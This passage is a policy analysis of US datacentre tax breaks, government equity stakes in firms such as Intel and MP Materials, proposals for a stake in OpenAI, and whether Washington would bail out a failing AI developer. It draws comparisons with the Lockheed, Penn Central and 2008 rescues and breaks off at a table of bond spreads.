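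Leases matter just as much in Texas. If legislators end the sales tax exemption, lease terms will determine whether landlords or tenants pay the tax, according to The National Law Review. The Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *Data Centers in Texas*, the official list of exempt sites, gives the owner, occupant and operator of each. It lists Oracle as the occupant of eight sites on the Stargate campus in Abilene, but OpenAI does not appear on the list by name. The campus's builders include Crusoe, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, with finance from JPMorgan Chase, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).

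Other frontier developers appear on the list of companies that may use the exemption. Anthropic is listed as the occupant of three Texas sites, and Google appears at many. In November 2026, SpaceX registered as the owner, occupant and operator of a "Starbase Super Compute Facility". The list gives no dollar amounts, so it doesn't show how much each company saves.

Where amounts are public, a few very large companies receive most of the benefit. In Indiana, Amazon received more than 83% of the benefit from the state's tax exemption in 2025. Signal Ohio reports that Ohio has committed $2.3 billion in exemptions, including $600 million each to affiliates of Google, Meta and Amazon. Those three receive 78% of the total. Landlords such as Vantage and QTS receive less than $100 million each.

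Google and Meta train their own frontier models, so they benefit directly from subsidies. Amazon rents computing power to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and may or may not pass its savings on to them. At Three Mile Island, the power company benefits first, and Microsoft gains a supply of electricity. Counting all of these subsidies as "subsidies for AI developers" would exaggerate what OpenAI and Anthropic receive.

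### Competition for investment or dependence on a developer?

A tax break that any datacentre can use mainly shows that states compete for investment. Texas created its exemption in 2013, years before ChatGPT, and it cost the state only $5.4 million in 2015. The exempt sites include those of the bank Wells Fargo, the insurer State Farm and several bitcoin miners. The federal write-off is also weak evidence that AI firms are becoming indispensable, because companies in other industries can use it.

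States and towns may give these tax breaks without needing to. Amazon's campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, cost St. Joseph County $38 million in lost property tax in the first half of 2026, according to Indiana Public Media's *Several Indiana cities sour on local tax breaks for data centers* (2026). Officials had told the county council that Amazon would leave without the abatement, but Randy Figg, a councillor who voted for it, now doubts that.

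Two other companies' decisions support his argument. Beecher Local's *Cautionary advice to governments granting overzealous tax breaks* (2026) reports that Microsoft declined tax breaks in the same county in early 2026. In October the datacentre company Digital Realty accepted a site in Kokomo, Indiana, with no local abatement. Neither case proves that datacentres need no help, since Indiana also has a state sales-tax exemption. But how companies act without a tax break is better evidence than the promises they make to get one. An abatement agreement published by Haskell County, Texas, states that a Crusoe project would not go ahead without the tax cut, but both sides had reason to put that in writing.

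Help designed for one company is a stronger sign that a government values that company than help open to any firm. Fortune (2026) reports that Louisiana is offering Meta $3.3 billion in tax breaks for a single datacentre. Between 2014 and 2018, Ohio signed separate agreements with Amazon, Meta and Google that exempt their datacentre equipment from tax for up to 40 years, according to the Ohio House of Representatives. But states make similar offers for car factories. Ohio wanted buildings, payrolls and investment, and it signed these deals before frontier AI models were commercially important.

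A national-security justification for a subsidy would be stronger evidence that AI firms are becoming indispensable to the state, depending on who gives it. Executives promoted the Abilene project as a way to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, according to KTTZ (2026), and the city cut its property tax on the project by 85%. But *Project Radiance* (2025), from the city's development agency, the Development Corporation of Abilene, emphasised 400 jobs and $22.6 million a year in city property tax. The city therefore had an ordinary economic reason to help, regardless of what the executives believed about China.

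Federal aid to a named AI developer would be strong evidence that the state depends on it, if officials also described the defence or intelligence work that would stop without the aid. The Three Mile Island loan is weaker evidence because it finances a power plant, and the plant's customer, Microsoft, already had other sources of electricity. Federal guarantees for AI companies' own debts, which some in the industry have suggested, would be stronger evidence than the loan.

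Subsidies can also make a town depend on a datacentre. Abilene expects $22.6 million a year from its datacentre, equal to 32% of the city's budgeted property-tax revenue in 2025. Losing that money would hurt the city, but it only needs a company that pays tax on the site, whether or not that company's customer is OpenAI.

### The backlash of 2026

In 2026 legislators in at least 25 states proposed repealing or restricting datacentre subsidies. Eight states passed such laws, but only Maine repealed every subsidy it offered, according to CBPP. The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their programmes.

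Several states took smaller steps or failed to agree. Washington State ended its tax exemption for replacement equipment, as The Spokesman-Review's *WA data centers lose tax exemptions starting July 1* reports, and its governor now wants to end the one for new equipment too. Virginia's Senate voted to abolish the state's exemption, but legislators eventually kept it and introduced a tax on the electricity that datacentres use, according to Taylor's *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (2026). Pennsylvania's House voted for repeal in June, as the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry* (2026) reports, yet companies were still using the exemption in November.

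Several proposals in Congress would stop datacentres from using the 100% federal write-off, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, has proposed a federal tax equal to the state and local incentives a datacentre receives, which would cancel their value.

Politicians of both parties evidently think they can withdraw datacentre subsidies without losing anything they need, which weakens the case that the subsidies prove AI firms are indispensable. However, most of these politicians are responsible for state budgets and household electricity bills, not for the Pentagon's software.

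Texas may soon provide the best test of whether the companies need the money. On 9 November 2026 legislators filed at least five bills to end the state's exemption, and 23 of the 31 senators and senators-elect backed one of them, SB 293, the same day. It would also end the exemption for datacentres that already have it, so Oracle, Google, Anthropic and SpaceX could have to pay 6.25% on new equipment at their Texas sites. A rival bill in the House would let existing exemptions expire on schedule. If companies kept building in Texas at the same pace after a full repeal, they would probably have built there without the exemption.

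## What does it mean when the US government takes shares in a technology firm?

By December 2026 the Trump administration had acquired, or announced deals to acquire, shares or similar rights in 41 companies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the count, which CBS News reported in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The companies include chipmakers, mining firms and a steelmaker. No frontier AI developer appears to have signed such a deal, although OpenAI has offered the government 5% of its shares.

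The US government's largest share purchases in technology firms so far are better evidence that officials worry about relying on Taiwan and China than that the state cannot do without those firms. In these deals, the government bought into companies that it hopes will replace a foreign supplier. A shareholding can look like proof that a firm is indispensable because it singles out that firm, whereas any company that qualifies can use most datacentre subsidies.

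### What each instrument gives the state

A 10% holding can bring a great deal of power or almost none, depending on the type of share and what the holder has agreed to.

| Instrument | What the state gets in money | What the state gets in control |
|---|---|---|
| Common stock | A proportional share of the company's profits and value, after everyone else has been paid | Votes, unless the state agrees to limit them |
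| Preferred stock | Payment ahead of common shareholders, often with a right to convert into common stock | Usually few votes before conversion |
| Warrant | A profit if the share price rises above a fixed purchase price | None until the state uses it to buy shares |
| Golden share | Usually nothing | A veto over certain decisions, whatever the state's share of ownership |
| Revenue share | A cut of certain sales, even if the company makes a loss | None by itself |

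The US government allows Nvidia and AMD to sell certain chips to China and takes a share of the revenue, according to *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. A January 2026 licensing rule made the arrangement more formal. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* estimates the government's share at 15–20%.

### Did the Intel stake cost $8.9 billion or $11.1 billion?

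Intel is the only US-headquartered company that can manufacture advanced chips. In August 2025, days after calling for its chief executive to resign, Trump asked the company for a stake. He recalled telling Intel, "I think you should pay us 10% of your company" (Fortune, 2025). Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, gives the terms of the deal.

The US government paid $8.9 billion for its stake in Intel. The $11.1 billion figure also reported in the press includes grants Intel had already received.

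| Part of the total | Amount | Shares the government receives |
|---|---|---|
| Factory grants awarded but not yet paid | $5.7 billion | 274.6 million, at closing |
| Payments for making secure chips for the Pentagon | $3.2 billion | 158.7 million, as Intel receives the money |
| **Price of the stake** | **$8.9 billion** | **433.3 million** |
| Grants already paid | $2.2 billion | None |
| **Total federal support** | **$11.1 billion** | **433.3 million** |

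Whether the deal looks cheap depends on which figure is used. At $8.9 billion, the government paid $20.47 a share, about 17% below the market price of $24.80. At $11.1 billion, it would have paid about $25.60, slightly above the market. Fortune described the stake as a conversion of $11.1 billion but calculated a paper gain of $1.9 billion, which is correct only at the lower price.

The $2.2 billion still affected the bargain because, according to Intel's press release, the government gave up its rights to reclaim that money and to share in Intel's profits. Nobody has published a value for those rights. Washington had already awarded the $8.9 billion, so the deal added little new support. Intel received the factory grants sooner and with fewer conditions, and the government received shares.

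The US government's shares in Intel bring little direct control over the company. The government has no board seat and must vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can vote freely if a proposal would damage its relationship with Intel or breach their agreement. The shares carry votes, although Fortune called them "non-voting".

The warrant is a stronger constraint. It lets the government buy about 240 million more shares at $20 each if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the government's stake was worth $42 billion by July 2026. That implies a price of about $97 a share, at which the warrant would bring the government a profit of about $18.5 billion at the expense of Intel's other owners. This gives Intel a strong financial reason not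 to sell its factories, although the government cannot forbid a sale.

The deal closed on 27 August 2025 (Intel, 2025), and the government could not sell any of its Intel shares for a year afterwards. It can now sell them, but only through offerings that banks market to many investors, so it cannot sell its whole stake to one buyer. Its percentage stake can also shrink when Intel issues new shares. In August 2026, Intel agreed to sell 210.5 million new shares (Intel, 2026), which alone would reduce a 9.9% stake to about 9.4%.

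The stake is only partial evidence that Washington depends on Intel. CSIS notes that factories in Taiwan make over 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including those that Nvidia designs. If Intel closed, the supply of AI chips would continue, but the United States would lose its best hope of replacing Taiwan as a supplier. The secure chips for the Pentagon would be better evidence that Washington depends on Intel now if no other company could soon make them.

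### Other deals: magnets, steel and quantum computers

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which runs the only rare-earth mine in the United States. Rare earths are metals used in powerful magnets, and nearly every American weapon system needs them. The Pentagon can convert its stock into common shares at $30.03 each, and it has a warrant to buy more at the same price. Converting the stock and exercising the warrant would give it about 15% of the company, according to MP Materials (2025).

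The Pentagon's other promises to MP Materials are better evidence of dependence than the shares, because it can sell shares but has committed itself to these promises for a decade. For ten years it guarantees the company at least $110 a kilogram for its main rare-earth product, so if the market price fell to $80, the Pentagon would have to pay the other $30. It also promised that buyers would take every magnet from a new factory for ten years, and it offered a $150 million loan. The United States imports 72% of its rare earths from China, so MP Materials comes closer than any other company in these deals to being a supplier the state could not replace in time.

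The government took control of some decisions at U.S. Steel without buying any of the company. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion in June 2025, it accepted a golden share as a condition of approval. The share brings no economic benefit and the government cannot sell it, according to the law firm Cravath. AP's *Trump gets ‘golden share’ power in US Steel buyout* reports that it lets Trump appoint a director and veto decisions such as closing plants, moving jobs abroad or changing the company's name. Under later presidents, the Treasury and Commerce departments will hold these powers.

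In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) declared that American national security "depends on the continued operation" of the company. This is an unusually direct claim of dependence, but he made it while using veto powers he had obtained by threatening to block the company's sale. Those powers also protect the mills and their jobs more than they protect the company's new owners.

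In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent worth $2.013 billion with nine companies, according to *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies* (2026). The companies are developing quantum computers, which use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary machines. IBM is due to receive $1 billion and GlobalFoundries $375 million, Manufacturing Dive reports. The remaining $638 million is for Atom Computing, Diraq, D-Wave, Infleqtion, PsiQuantum, Quantinuum and Rigetti.

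The government would receive minority stakes that give it no control. Reuters reported stakes in all nine firms, and CBS News puts the GlobalFoundries stake at about 2%. The deals are still letters of intent, which Roytburg describes as closer to outline terms than to final contracts. The government has also spread its money over rival designs instead of backing one firm. This suggests that officials want a quantum industry but do not yet know which company, if any, they will need.

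### What have officials discussed with frontier developers?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025. In April 2026 the company published a policy paper calling for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a share in AI's growth. Reuters, citing the news site NOTUS, reported that by June officials were discussing whether developers might hand over shares voluntarily. Trump said such a partnership "could be a beautiful thing" (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*).

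In July the Financial Times reported a more specific proposal for each leading American developer to give 5% of its shares to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays dividends. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) relays that the talks were at an early stage and that the plan might need an act of Congress.

The 5% stake offered was worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, and is worth $62.5 billion at November's valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the fund could pay out 5% of that each year, every American would receive about $9 a year. OpenAI is losing money, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to pay this.

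In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would make large AI companies pay a one-time tax of half their shares, to be held in a public fund. It would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI, including datacentres and advanced robotics. Companies such as Google would have to separate their AI businesses from the rest within 90 days. The president would nominate seven commissioners from names supplied by Congress, and they would use the fund's votes to block decisions they considered harmful.

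Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The fund would own half of each company, so if AI companies lost value, it would bear half of the loss and its payments would shrink. Sanders argues that the companies would bear the losses and the government would not, but this is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares.

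Reuters reported in June that Anthropic was not discussing a stake with the administration, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) repeated this in July. The company does not seem to oppose the idea in principle, since it has suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI. But in June it was under an export control that it opposed and was fighting the Pentagon in court.

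The OpenAI plan had apparently not become a deal by early December 2026, since Mint still described it in late November as a proposal Altman had discussed in July. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reported in June that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured putting any shares in investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a national wealth fund. It also gave Sanders's bill virtually no chance of passing. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the Cato Institute, expects them to begin by investigating the stakes the government already has.

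### Five questions to ask about a stake

The size of a stake is a poor guide to why the government took it. The answers to five questions are more useful.

| Question | Intel | OpenAI proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it? | Trump | OpenAI |
| What did the government pay? | $8.9 billion that it had already awarded to Intel | Apparently nothing |
| Was the firm in trouble? | It was struggling but not close to collapse. | It is losing money but can still raise large sums from investors. |
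| What rights come with it? | Votes that mostly follow the board, and a warrant that discourages a sale of the factories | Undecided |
| How can the government sell? | Through broad public offerings since August 2026 | Undecided |

Officials who ask for a stake in a firm may want to protect something they need, or they may simply want a stake. In July 2026 Lutnick reportedly demanded 51% of Pure Lithium, a battery start-up, according to the Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick's Federal Takeover Attempt*. He is said to have argued that federal agencies needed control of the company to use its batteries, yet he also asked for 100 of them to test, so the government could not already have depended on them.

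OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake to the US government mainly shows what OpenAI wants. The offer became public while the White House was asking the company to limit the release of a new model, and *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) describes it as an attempt to ease political pressure. The offer also treats all leading developers alike, so even if the government accepted, the stake would not show that OpenAI was harder to replace than its rivals.

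If the government bought shares in a firm with new public money, that would be a sign of support. In the Intel deal, officials instead changed the terms of existing aid, and under the OpenAI plan, the company's shareholders would be supporting the public.

What a government stake means depends partly on whether the firm was in trouble. In 2008 and 2009 the government took shares in General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG when it rescued them, and it later sold the shares. The news site SAN contrasts those rescues with the government's stakes in Intel and MP Materials, neither of which was about to collapse. Officials who invest in a healthy company may think it strategically important, or may only want a return.

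Nvidia shows that a firm can be very important to the state without a government stake. Its chips run most of the leading models. Trump said in November 2026 that it was "probably not too late" to take a share of the company, but Bessent objected that Nvidia does not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). Bessent treated a stake as help for a weak company, whereas Trump has described the Intel stake as a payment to the country. If Bessent's view prevails, the firms that are hardest to replace may be among the least likely to have the state as a shareholder.

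The rights attached to the golden share give the government more say over U.S. Steel than its stake of nearly 10% gives it over Intel. A similar share in an AI developer would be good evidence that the government depends on the company if it let officials stop the company from ending its service to the military. Deutscher notes that it is unclear whether officials will seek one. Officials can also influence a company without owning any of it. CBS News reports that the White House was instrumental in getting Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive that November.

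If the government can sell its shares freely, the stake may be an investment. If it has to hold them permanently, as with the golden share, officials probably want lasting influence. A fund on the Alaska model could have rules that allow it to sell freely or require it to hold the shares permanently.

To answer these questions for a listed company, an analyst can start with its Form 8-K, which should separate shares already issued from those still to come. Private companies don't file these forms. The government has no single list of its holdings, so the best sources are trackers run by two think tanks. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) counted 30 deals worth $26.7 billion by the summer of 2026, while the Cato Institute lists 41 companies, including some whose deals are not final. Federal budgets record share purchases as spending but do not show later gains, so they omit the rise in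 Intel's value.

### Would a stake make the government a biased regulator?

A government that owns part of a company can lose money by regulating it. If it held 5% of OpenAI, a safety rule that reduced the company's value by a tenth would cost the public about $6 billion. DeHaven compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. The government might weaken rules for the whole industry, and might also favour the companies it partly owns when it awards contracts or export licences.

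The revenue share on chips already creates a conflict of this kind. The Commerce Department decides which AI chips Nvidia may sell to China, and the Treasury earns money from each sale. An official who blocks a sale on security grounds therefore also gives up government revenue.

There is less evidence that ownership has changed officials' decisions. Cato's main example is that Trump and Lutnick reportedly pressed Apple to have Intel make some of its chips while Apple was seeking tariff relief. But they did this in the summer of 2025, around the time the government acquired its stake in Intel, and they may have wanted to help Intel even without the stake.

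Defenders of government stakes can argue that the right terms would limit the conflict. CSIS thinks Intel's terms ease the fear of political interference, because the government has no board seat and usually votes with management. But officials still have a financial reason to treat Intel gently. Equal stakes in every leading developer, as Altman proposes, would give officials less reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic. Officials would still have a reason to protect those developers from new competitors and costly rules.

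The government already has a financial interest in companies it does not own, because it collects 21% of their taxable profits. A 5% stake would add to that interest. But unlike the tax, a stake in only one company gives officials a special reason to favour it over an equally profitable rival.

Sanders draws the opposite conclusion from the critics and wants the government to use its shares to restrain AI companies. His commissioners would have to promote public safety and worker welfare as well as the fund's financial health, and follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. They might accept a lower share price for a safer product. But they would also have to decide how much of Americans' yearly payments to give up for that safety, and those payments would be popular.

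The president's own investments create a separate conflict of interest. Roytburg reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. Trump also holds tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia stock. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict.

The best test would compare how regulators treat firms the government partly owns with how they treat similar firms in which it has no stake. In June 2026, the government restricted Anthropic's most advanced models when it owned none of the company. If it later owned 5% of OpenAI and left a model with similar risks unrestricted, the critics would have a much stronger case.

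### Would it make a rescue more likely?

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* raises the concern that a government with shares in OpenAI would be more likely to bail it out. Officials would not want a public investment to become worthless, and its failure could also hurt them politically. CSIS notes that Republicans used the failure of Solyndra, a company with a federal loan guarantee, against the Obama administration, while ignoring the success of a similar guarantee for Tesla.

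Owning shares would give the government little financial reason to rescue an AI developer, because the shares would have lost most of their value by the time a rescue was needed. If OpenAI's total value had fallen to $50 billion, a 5% government stake would be worth $2.5 billion. Spending tens of billions to protect that stake would make little sense, particularly when other shareholders would receive 95% of any recovery. The government would still have a political motive, because voters would remember what the stake had been worth.

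Sanders's plan would create a much larger financial motive, since the public would own half of each company. His bill would forbid using the fund's money to bail out AI companies, but a later Congress could pay for a rescue with other money or change the law.

Past rescues do not show whether owning shares in a company leads the government to rescue it. In 2008 and 2009, the government acquired shares because it was rescuing the companies. Intel has not been a test either, because its share price has risen since the deal.

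A stake could still affect a company long before any crisis if investors took it as a sign that the government would protect the company. Cato argues that private money follows the government's choices for this reason. Pure Lithium's lawyers expected the opposite and warned that the majority stake Lutnick wanted would "cripple" the company's ability to raise capital. Lenders might react differently to a 5% stake. If OpenAI and the government reach a deal, the interest rate on OpenAI's debt in the following days would be an early indication of what lenders think.

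## Would the US government rescue a failing AI developer?

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies borrow to buy datacentre chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied "Exactly", according to a letter to the company from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). By the end of the next day OpenAI had withdrawn the idea and the White House had ruled out a bailout.

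The government's refusal to rescue AI developers is believable if one fails while its rivals stay healthy, but less so if the whole industry runs short of money at once. Even then, past rescues suggest that officials would have more reason to protect lenders and keep datacentres running than to save a developer's owners.

### What did OpenAI and the White House rule out?

Friar retracted the remark within hours. She wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*. On 6 November Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its datacentres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that lose in the market. He still called on governments to build AI infrastructure,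 according to The National's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says he doesn't want US guarantee for AI investment* (2025).

Altman's denial was narrower than it seemed. Nine days before Friar's interview, OpenAI had asked the White House science office for grants, loans or loan guarantees to help expand American manufacturing, including production of power grid parts. It also wanted the 35% tax credit for chip factories extended to AI servers and datacentres. Warren points out that OpenAI would benefit greatly from industry-wide help, even without a guarantee of its own. Leicht thinks critics were unfair to treat such requests as pleas for a bailout, and he considers some of the requests sound policy.

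Under a loan guarantee, the government promises in advance to repay a lender if the borrower cannot, so the lender charges less interest. In a bailout, the government rescues a company that is already failing. Friar had asked for a guarantee, but the White House publicly replied by ruling out a bailout. A guarantee can still lead to a bailout, because a government that would have to repay the loans if the borrower failed may find it cheaper to keep the borrower in business.

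### "If one fails, others will take its place"

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI because the United States had at least five major frontier companies. "If one fails, others will take its place," he wrote in a post quoted in Semafor's *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*. Unnamed officials then confirmed that a backstop was not being considered, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

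This argument depends on substitutability, meaning how quickly, cheaply and completely a customer can replace one supplier with another. It assumes that the surviving companies' models are good enough, and that they have the computing power and security approvals to take on new customers. The Pentagon's seven-month move away from Claude supports both assumptions, at least for a customer that can wait. The number of companies could also shrink. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that Sacks himself called the race "highly dynamic" in August 2025 and said the situation could change.

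The argument also depends on the other companies surviving whatever brought the first one down. In November 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave OpenAI and Anthropic a 9% chance each of declaring bankruptcy by 2027, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026). The chance of both failing would be less than 1% (9% of 9%) if the two risks were unrelated, and 9% if the same event, such as investors refusing to put in more money, would bankrupt both. The true figure is probably in between. Google and Meta rely far less on new investors, so the government would probably still have at least two suppliers.

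Sacks left out the failed company's debts and contracts. By June 2026 OpenAI had promised about $610 billion to four companies: $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft, $38 billion to Amazon and $22 billion to CoreWeave, which rents out datacentres. These figures come from Myers West, who warned senators that many of OpenAI's partners have similar deals with one another. If OpenAI failed, Google could serve ChatGPT's users, but it would have no reason to pay Oracle what OpenAI had promised.

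Weeks after ruling out a bailout, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal "would risk recession". He added, "We can't afford to go backwards." *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report by the anti-monopoly think tank Open Markets Institute, treats this as an early hint of a bailout request, but Sacks may only have been defending policies that encourage investment.

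His two statements can both be true, since the country might easily replace one developer and still suffer if the whole industry stopped spending. But he had promised no bailout "for AI", and the recession warning is a reason to break that promise. Estimates of how much growth depends on AI vary widely. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, cites a figure that AI accounted for over 90% of growth in the first half of 2025. The Open Markets Institute cites later data suggesting that AI added little or nothing to output that year.

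### Why might a refusal made in good times not last?

A promise never to rescue a company is most useful before a crisis, because it makes lenders careful. Once the crisis arrives, the lending has already happened and officials have to compare costs. If a rescue would cost $50 billion and a collapse would cost the economy $200 billion, the rescue would look cheaper, whatever officials had said before. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Lenders can anticipate it, so they may lend freely to a risky company despite the promise.

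The government's refusals have been vaguer in 2026, with officials denying that anyone would need a rescue rather than promising to refuse one. In October, during a fall in technology shares, Treasury Secretary Bessent dismissed the idea of "systemic" risk from the AI boom (Ruberry, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*, 2026). On 2 November Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that cash-rich companies might step in if another got into trouble (凤凰网, *纳指跌至7月低点，白宫称AI不缺钱*, 2026). Later that month he said AI companies were "printing money" and that profits at Anthropic and OpenAI were "through the roof". In fact Anthropic made an operating loss of nearly $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, although its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used (Mint, *AI boom replicating a dot-com bubble*).

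A private rescue is plausible for a single developer, but in a wider crash the rescuers could be short of money too. By October, Meta was already spending more cash than it earned, and in July the rating agency S&P had cut Oracle to one step above "junk", the grade for risky borrowers. Some companies have also taken on much of the risk. Nvidia, for example, provides a private version of the backstop Friar wanted. Its accounts list guarantees under which it could have to pay up to $118 billion, according to Horowitz in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*.

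A takeover would also make the government's next refusal to rescue a developer harder to believe. If a company is failing, competition law lets officials approve a merger they would normally block. If Google bought a bankrupt developer on those terms, Sacks's five companies would become four.

Political opposition makes a rescue less likely. Horowitz, a conservative columnist, opposes one, and so do leading progressives. In October 2026 two senior House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, drafted a resolution against giving extra funds or "exceptional regulatory support" to companies that an AI crash pushes towards insolvency, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. Their party takes control of Congress in January. Leicht thinks the backstop episode made a rescue harder because it alerted critics and led the White House to publicly refuse one.

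Rivalry with China could outweigh all this. Shakeel Hashim, a technology journalist quoted by Semafor, argues that public money is the "natural endpoint" if winning the AI race is a matter of national survival. Officials who use that argument to oppose AI rules would find it awkward to drop it when a developer is going bankrupt.

### Lockheed and Penn Central

The Open Markets Institute describes two requests for rescue that Congress received within about a year of each other, one of which it refused and the other it granted. In 1970 the Penn Central railway was close to bankruptcy and asked the federal government for help. Its supporters warned that tens of thousands of jobs were at risk and that the damage would spread through the country's rail network. President Nixon and the Federal Reserve backed a rescue, but Congress would not pay for one, and Penn Central went bankrupt that June.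 Congress then passed laws to save the useful parts of the railway, which led to the creation of Amtrak, the publicly funded passenger service, among other things.

Lockheed had similar debts but a better argument for a rescue, because it was the largest US defence contractor. In August 1971 Congress guaranteed $250 million of loans to the company, equal to about $1.9 billion today. The Senate approved the guarantee by a single vote. Private banks lent the money, and the government would have had to repay them only if Lockheed could not. Supporters argued that the country's security required Lockheed to stay in business, so they did not need to show that its bankruptcy would spread to other companies.

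An AI developer could make the same argument, but with weaker evidence. The Pentagon replaced Claude in seven months, whereas a new military aircraft takes years to design and build. Even in Lockheed's case, much of the trouble came from a civilian airliner, the TriStar, and a bankruptcy court might have kept the military factories running. A court could similarly keep a developer's classified services running while dealing with the developer's datacentre debts.

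The sums are also far larger now. OpenAI's promises to its four partners total more than 300 times the Lockheed guarantee, adjusted for inflation. The government would not have to cover all of them, but lenders might not trust a guarantee that covered only a small part.

### The banks and the carmakers

The bank rescues of 2008 began with Bear Stearns, an investment bank with hundreds of billions of dollars under management and close ties to other financial companies. In March the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it money to stay open. When that failed, JPMorgan Chase bought the bank, and the New York Fed agreed to take on up to $30 billion of the losses. The deal was so unpopular that officials let another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, go bankrupt in September. Panic spread almost at once to the insurer AIG, and the Federal Reserve rescued it with support worth more than $270 billion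 in today's money. Congress then paid to rescue most of the industry, with cash for banks, loan guarantees and purchases of bad assets.

Bank failures raise fears of contagion, in which one company's failure brings down others. A bankruptcy freezes a bank's assets, so other banks and their customers may lose access to money they need that day. The Open Markets Institute argues that AI companies are different because people do not keep their wages in them, and that they can go through ordinary bankruptcy. This argument is convincing about the developers themselves, but less reassuring about the people who lent money for datacentres. Ramzanali notes that much of this money comes from private credit funds, which invest on behalf of pension savers and life insurers, and that heavy losses could make lenders stop lending to businesses unrelated to AI. In that case the government might rescue a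 fund or an insurer and let the developer fail.

The government rescued General Motors and Chrysler for a different reason. They employed hundreds of thousands of people, and their failure would also have hurt parts suppliers and dealers. An initial $25 billion was not enough, so the government put both companies through a prearranged bankruptcy and lent them money to keep operating while they cut their debts. This took weeks, though the process can take years for much smaller companies. The government provided $80 billion in all and later recovered most of it.

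The General Motors rescue is more relevant for its method than for its motive of saving jobs, because General Motors had about 242,000 employees in 2008, while OpenAI had roughly 4,000 in early 2026. The government let General Motors go bankrupt but kept it operating. That is probably the best model officials have if they want to protect an AI developer's service without protecting its investors.

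### How can an implicit guarantee be measured?

Investors may expect a rescue that nobody has promised. This belief is called an implicit guarantee, and it has a value because a company that lenders think is protected can borrow more cheaply. To measure it, an analyst compares the interest the company pays with what it would pay if nobody expected help:

yearly value = debt × (interest rate without expected help − actual interest rate)

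If the expectation of a rescue lowers the interest rate on a company's $50 billion of debt by half a percentage point, the implicit guarantee is worth $250 million a year to the company. The government pays nothing while the company survives, so this benefit does not appear in any budget.

The actual rate is easy to find if the company's bonds trade publicly. The other rate is an estimate, and there are several ways to make it:

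- **Credit ratings.** Some agencies give a bank one rating for its own strength and a higher one that includes expected government help. The analyst looks up how much less interest borrowers with the higher rating pay.
- **Similar companies.** The analyst finds borrowers with comparable debts and profits that no government would rescue. The comparison is poor if the protected company is unlike any other.
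- **News.** If officials unexpectedly rule out a rescue, the company's borrowing costs should rise more than those of similar companies. Sacks's post of 6 November 2025 would be a good event to study, although Friar's retraction had already given investors some of the news.

The interest rate a company pays can show how likely lenders think a government rescue is. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of defaulting each year, and its lenders would lose half their money if it did. They should then charge about one percentage point of extra interest to cover the expected loss (2% × 50%). If they charge only half a point extra, they may be assuming a 50% chance that the government would repay them if the company defaulted. Real lenders also charge for uncertainty and for bonds that are hard to sell, so this is only a rough guide.

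### What do lenders seem to expect?

Bond prices show how worried investors are about AI companies, but they do not separate the risk of default from the chance of a rescue. *CoreWeave Anleihen* (2026) reports on a Reuters analysis from 2 December 2026 that measured how much more interest AI companies' bonds pay than safe benchmark bonds. The figures are medians over three months.

| Borrower | Extra interest, in percentage points |
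|---|---|
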